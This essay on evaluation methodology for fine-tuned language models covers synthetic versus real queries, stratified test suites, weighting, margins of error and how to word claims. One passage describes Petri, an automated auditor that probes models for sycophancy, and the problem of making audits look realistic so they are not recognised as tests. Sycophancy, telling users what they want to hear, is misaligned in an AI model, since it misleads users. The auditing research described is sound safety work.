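The researchers then added a second reward from a model trained on preferences. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFEval dropped to 86.1 and IFBench to 30, erasing most of the progress on new constraints. They also changed other training settings in this run, which may account for part of the loss. Anyone using only IFEval would have seen a 6-point drop and might have rejected the change that raised the AlpacaEval score.

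### The same problem in search

Some of the clearest evidence that test prompts can exaggerate an advantage comes from outside fine-tuning. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, and developers often test the search with synthetic queries because they have few real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares real and synthetic queries on the chatbot of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. The chatbot declines to answer if the search finds nothing, so its quality depends largely on the share of queries that return at least one result.

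The two main candidates tested were Hybrid and HyDE. Hybrid matches articles to the query by both keywords and meaning. HyDE has a language model write an imaginary answer, then looks for articles that resemble it. Including the time to write the reply, Hybrid took 37 seconds per query and HyDE took 96.

On 1,000 queries from real users, Hybrid returned at least one result for 72.2% and HyDE for 86.4%, a lead of 14.2 points. On 1,000 synthetic keyword queries, HyDE led by 32.9 points. Both tests used the same articles and search software, and counting results requires no judge, so the difference must have come from the queries. A developer who saw only the synthetic result might have accepted HyDE's long wait for every user.

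A model had shortened the synthetic queries in this comparison to keyword phrases to match how real users write, but their content was still more detailed than that of real queries. A typical synthetic query is "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", while a real user might type only "human anatomy".

Hussain and Nielbo also report a wider gap, with over 90% of requests appearing to need a language model's help based on synthetic queries, compared with 27.8% based on real ones. They don't seem to have used the same rule for both figures. The 27.8% are the real queries for which Hybrid found nothing. HyDE found results for at most 95% of the synthetic queries and led Hybrid by 32.9 points on the keyword ones, so Hybrid must have failed on roughly 40% of those. The like-for-like comparison is therefore about 40% against 28%, which is still a large enough difference to affect what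 a developer would build.

A second study, *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), compared three search set-ups by how often the right document was among the first five results. All three scored 29 to 37 points lower on real queries than on synthetic ones. The set-up that did best on synthetic queries dropped the most, leaving the three practically equal on real queries.

The two studies give opposite accounts of when keyword matching helps. In the Danish encyclopedia, it worked well on short real queries, and adding it raised the share of queries with results from 62.6% to 72.2%. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, it worked better on the long synthetic queries and didn't help with the short real ones. With it, the system found the right document for 52.7% of real queries and took 2.70 seconds, compared with 54.5% and 1.57 seconds without it. Users in both studies wrote shorter queries than the synthetic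 ones, but neither team could have chosen a search method from that fact alone.

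## Designing and reporting a broader test suite

A developer can avoid many of these surprises by building the test suite around the requests it is meant to represent. There is little official guidance on how to do this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide from early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. The procedure below relies mostly on survey statistics, which has long used small samples to describe large, varied populations.

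1. Name the target population, including the product, its users, the period and the languages.
2. Choose the dimensions on which the method's gain may plausibly differ. For example, a method trained only on single messages may help less in long conversations.
3. Cross these dimensions to form a grid. Each cell is a combination of intent, writing style and task form, such as a hurried request for a letter in a single answer.
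4. Decide which cells to fill. Some combinations are impossible and others very rare. List the empty cells with their estimated share of use, because they lower the suite's coverage.
5. Draw prompts at random within each cell.
6. Score each slice separately, then combine the results using weights.
7. Keep some prompts, and preferably some whole cells, unseen until development is over, as the Tülu 3 team did with whole benchmarks.

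Companies often review the conversations that users complained about, but these are a poor substitute for a random sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this with PRISM, a set of 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100. They made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. The error in estimated average satisfaction persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less often than they should. A company can still include extra complaints if it knows how much more likely they were to be chosen and uses weights to correct for this.

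### A budget of 1,000 prompts

Suppose the phone company distinguishes four intents, three task forms and five writing styles, which makes 60 cells. Nearly all requests fall into the four combinations of intent and form used earlier: typed letters (40%), typed questions about whether to pay (30%), photographed bills (20%) and disputes to file with tools (10%). Crossing these with the five styles leaves 20 cells. The styles are hurried (40%), careful (30%), learners' English (15%), spoken phrasing (10%) and dialect (5%). If each combination has this same mix of styles, the largest cell is hurried letters, with 16% of requests, and the smallest is disputes in dialect, with 0.5%.

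With 1,000 prompts, the company could sample in proportion to use or take 50 prompts from each cell. It could also compromise by taking 25 from each cell and distributing the other 500 in proportion to use. The table gives the number of prompts and the standard error in percentage points, assuming a win rate of 50% everywhere. For a cell of 50, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7 points.

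| | In proportion to use | Equal numbers per cell | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried letters | 160 prompts, 4.0 | 50 prompts, 7.1 | 105 prompts, 4.9 |
| Disputes in dialect | 5 prompts, 22.4 | 50 prompts, 7.1 | 28 prompts, 9.4 |
| All letters | 400 prompts, 2.5 | 250 prompts, 3.8 | 325 prompts, 2.9 |
| All disputes filed with tools | 100 prompts, 5.0 | 250 prompts, 3.8 | 175 prompts, 4.2 |
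| All requests | 1,000 prompts, 1.6 | 1,000 prompts, 2.1 | 1,000 prompts, 1.7 |

Proportional sampling gives almost no information about disputes in dialect, while sampling equal numbers makes the overall result less precise. The compromise between the two seems the best choice here, since it reduces overall precision by only 0.1 points.

Except with proportional sampling, the overall estimate needs weights. If $W_k$ is the win rate in cell $k$, $n_k$ its number of prompts and $p_k$ its share of real use, then

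$$\hat{W} = \sum_k p_k W_k, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2\,\frac{W_k(1-W_k)}{n_k}}$$

This amounts to weighting each prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. With equal numbers of prompts per cell, each hurried letter gets a weight of 3.2 and each dispute in dialect a weight of 0.1. The company's method changed the win rates for the four kinds of request by 10, 4, 0 and −6 points. A plain average over this sample gives a gain of 2.0 points, while the weighted average gives the correct 4.6.

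Fixing the number of prompts in each cell, called stratified sampling, also removes some chance variation. With a simple random sample, the result depends partly on how many letters happen to be in it. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) gives this part of the variance as the sum of each group's share times the squared distance between its mean and the overall mean. If the win rates for the four kinds of request were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, fixing their numbers in proportion to use would lower the overall standard error from 1.5 to 1.4 points. Pinterest reports a tenfold reduction in the smallest effect it can detect, but its design also uses far more queries, because a language model labels them cheaply.

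Adding prompts to small cells makes the estimates for those cells more precise but does little for the overall estimate. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 7,798 student essays for people to grade. Sampling more from the groups where scores were hardest to predict gave the same standard error, 0.009, as sampling in proportion to group size.

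Even 50 prompts per cell can reveal only large effects. A true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the scores before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a gain is about the same as that of a single win rate, so a cell of 50 can reliably detect only a gain or loss of about 20 points or more. Individual cells are therefore useful for finding severe failures, while finer comparisons should use whole rows or columns of the grid. Miller calculates that reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, even with no randomness in the models' answers.

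### Why a full grid soon becomes unaffordable

Each new dimension multiplies the number of combinations to test. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how models handle news and politics, developed at the company Forum AI with academic co-authors. It classifies prompts by nine subject areas, four task types and five levels of complexity, from recalling facts to strategic questions. That makes 180 combinations, so writing 50 prompts for each would require 9,000 prompts. Adding five writing styles and four languages would raise the total to 180,000.

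A smaller design starts from one baseline cell, such as simple factual questions about economic policy in careful English, and varies one dimension at a time. With all five dimensions, this takes 23 cells, or 1,150 prompts. To test writing style, the evaluator can also rewrite the baseline prompts, check that the rewrites keep the original meaning, and treat all versions of one prompt as a group when calculating margins of error.

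This design misses combined effects. In the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, instructions to help users check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rating from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. Llama-4-Scout scored 1.25 without the instructions. An evaluator who had only these three results would expect Llama to reach the maximum with the instructions, but it scored 0.50. Each figure is an average over only 12 conversations, so Llama's drop may be chance. Still, the instructions clearly did not help it the way they helped Claude.

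The missing "is" that caused an error in Amazon's shopping assistant is another example of dimensions interacting, because a similar omission barely mattered on exam questions. An evaluator who suspects that two dimensions interact can test every combination of those two and vary the others one at a time. For the phone company, style and task form would be a sensible pair, since a badly worded message might cause a tool to act on the wrong bill.

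### Where the prompts come from

Goldfarb and colleagues use prompts from three sources. They take real questions from forums and social media and leave the wording mostly as it is. Experts write prompts for situations that such questions rarely cover, including edge cases and attempts to provoke bias. Language models write prompts to fill the remaining gaps, along with matching prompts for controlled comparisons, such as the same question from a left-wing and a right-wing user.

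Product logs are the best source for the common cells because they show how users word their prompts and how often each kind of prompt occurs. Forum questions are a weaker substitute because they are written to people, and *Mind the Gap* found that customers write less politely and less grammatically to a chatbot than to human staff.

Experts are better at finding rare, difficult cases, but how often they think of a problem doesn't show how often users have it. A small team may also write all its prompts in much the same way. The known limitations listed in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, include enlarging a prompt set with small changes to existing prompts. The suggested remedies include recruiting writers from several populations.

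Synthetic prompts are easy to produce, and language models can now imitate users' wording quite well. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic had a model write short descriptions of real prompts from WildChat, then trained other models to write prompts from those descriptions. An LLM judge found the resulting prompts much harder to tell from the originals than those an ordinary chat model wrote. The trained models did less well on coding requests, which came from outside WildChat.

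The researchers then gave a similar generator to Petri, an automated auditor that plays a user over many messages to find bad behavior in another model. They ran ten audits for each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge compared each audit with real WildChat conversations and had to pick the real one. With the generator, the judge mistook Petri's opening message for a real one 47% of the time, up from 23%. Random guessing would give 50%. The generator did not make the full conversations more convincing.

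The judge's explanations suggest why. It cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still cited a story that developed too neatly and a situation that looked like a test of harmful behavior. It also flagged real conversations about harmful situations as suspicious, so part of the problem lies in the subject, which no generator can change without changing the test. It rarely cited an overly neat story in real conversations.

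Synthetic prompts may therefore be good enough for cells with a single message, but conversations need to develop realistically as well as contain realistic sentences. The descriptions in this experiment came from real prompts. A developer who invents the descriptions could get natural-sounding messages containing requests that no customer would make.

A suite must also change over time, but its old and new results must stay comparable. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their prompts stable and replace the rest as events develop. They fix the stable part before each run and don't change it in response to models' scores. In a suite of 1,000 prompts, the 650 stable ones would allow comparisons over time with a standard error of about 2 points. They publish their scoring standards but keep the prompts secret so that companies can't train for them. Similarly, according to PYMNTS's *NIST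 Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But outsiders can't check whether secret prompts represent requests that people actually make. Publishing the number of prompts per cell, the sampling rules and some retired prompts would help.

### The case for a narrower suite

Broad tests cost more. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 for running one model on HELM, a large collection of tests, in 2022. Prices have changed since, but photographs, long conversations and tools still cost more to test than typed letters, and people may have to grade the answers. A developer who tests dozens of variants can't run everything each time, but could reasonably use a small suite during development and the broad one only for the final candidates. Kawano and colleagues also cite research on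 methods for choosing a small set of especially informative questions. None of these methods consistently beat a random subset when the tested model was better than those used to choose the questions.

Dividing a suite into slices makes each slice's result noisier, but averaging repeated answers removes part of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Statistical models can also make a slice's estimate more precise by using information from other slices. NIST found that this often worked for 22 language models on three benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues divided the PRISM ratings into 63 slices and predicted satisfaction in each from an LLM judge's scores and features of the conversations. For the quarter of slices with the noisiest estimates, this narrowed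 the average 95% interval from 15 points to 7 on the 100-point scale.

The method, called smoothing, pulls each noisy result toward its predicted value:

$$\hat{d}_k = \gamma_k d_k^{\text{measured}} + (1-\gamma_k)\, d_k^{\text{predicted}}, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + SE_k^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical distance between true and predicted values. Suppose the phone company measures a loss of 6 points in a cell with a standard error of 7, the other cells predict a gain of 5, and $\sigma$ is 6. Then $\gamma_k$ is 0.42 and the smoothed estimate is a gain of 0.3 points. Smoothing makes the slice results more accurate on average, but it can hide exactly the kind of exception that a broad suite is meant to find. The company should therefore report the unsmoothed result as well.

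Broad suites are also harder to score, because a judge that works for letters may fail on photographed bills. Ordinary margins of error leave out much of this uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) accounted for uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In his tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, and the gap grew with more data. A correction of that size would raise the 7-point standard error for a cell of 50 to between 15 and 24 points.

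One remedy is to have people check more answers in the slices where the judge is unreliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that this saves the most when the judge's reliability varies widely but is high on most answers. Better instructions for the judge also help. Goldfarb and colleagues built a judge from experts' standards for news sources, and it agreed with experts about which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79. Two judges that AI coding agents designed without the experts' help reached 0.03 and 0.30, though the comparison isn't entirely even because the agents also invented their own rating scales.

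The best argument for a narrower suite is that hard prompts separate strong models more clearly, which is why Arena-Hard filters for them. A broad suite can also include hard prompts within each kind of request. In the earlier example, model A won 80% of comparisons on the difficult fifth of requests and 50% on the rest. An evaluator who samples both groups equally and reports them separately would see the 80%, and could still calculate the 56% that users experience by weighting each group by its share of requests.

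### Rare but serious requests

Suppose one customer in 500 mentions that a medical alarm depends on the phone line and asks what to do about a disconnection notice. A proportional sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about two such messages. If the chatbot's share of safe answers to these messages fell from 100% to 50%, the overall score would drop by only 0.1 percentage points.

Rare requests deserve more weight than their frequency when a mistake does much more damage than usual, especially if it is hard to reverse or the user is unlikely to notice it. If $c_k$ is the cost of a failure in cell $k$, the evaluator can replace the weight $p_k$ with

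$$w_k = \frac{p_k c_k}{\sum_j p_j c_j}$$

If a bad answer about the alarm counts 500 times as much as a bad letter, this one cell accounts for half the score. The factor of 500 is a value judgment, and the weighted score no longer describes the average customer's experience. It is usually clearer to report the ordinary average and set a separate minimum standard for the dangerous requests.

Such a standard requires its own sample. If the chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen messages about alarms without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on less than 1% of such messages. Goldfarb and colleagues likewise include enough high-risk prompts for meaningful results, but don't say how many.

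### Wording a claim

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the paired difference between models and the margin of error of that difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates these margins from the output of common evaluation programs. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a short form for also reporting the system around the model, the users and tasks, and which combinations of these the evidence covers. They allow "not measured" as an answer, so researchers who didn't test any photographed bills can say so.

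With the compromise sample of 1,000 prompts, the phone company's report might contain these results:

| Request | Share of use | Prompts | Gain | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a letter | 40% | 325 | +10 | ±5.6 |
| Say whether to pay | 30% | 275 | +4 | ±6.2 |
| Read a photographed bill | 20% | 225 | 0 | ±6.9 |
| File the dispute with tools | 10% | 175 | −6 | ±8.2 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 1,000 | +4.6 | ±3.3 |

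The company can say that this fine-tuned model is better at letters and better on average for its customers, but not that it is better at every kind of request. It can't yet tell whether the model got worse on requests about filing disputes. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 4-point gain on questions about paying, the company would need about 1,200 prompts of that kind alone.

Testing many slices also produces false discoveries. Even if a method had no effect, there would be about a 64% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one of 20 independent slices at the usual 5% level. Researchers should therefore name the important slices before they see the results, and decide whether their main claim concerns the average or each slice.

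A paper on a new method can defend different wordings depending on its evidence:

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Our fine-tuned model improves on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard." | A clear paired gain on each benchmark |
| "Our method improves on these benchmarks." | The same gain over several training runs |
| "Our method improves the average result for this company's customers." | Several training runs, and a random sample of customers' requests with correct weights |
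| "Our method improves across these named slices: typed English letters, questions about paying and photographed bills." | Several training runs, and a clear gain on each named slice |
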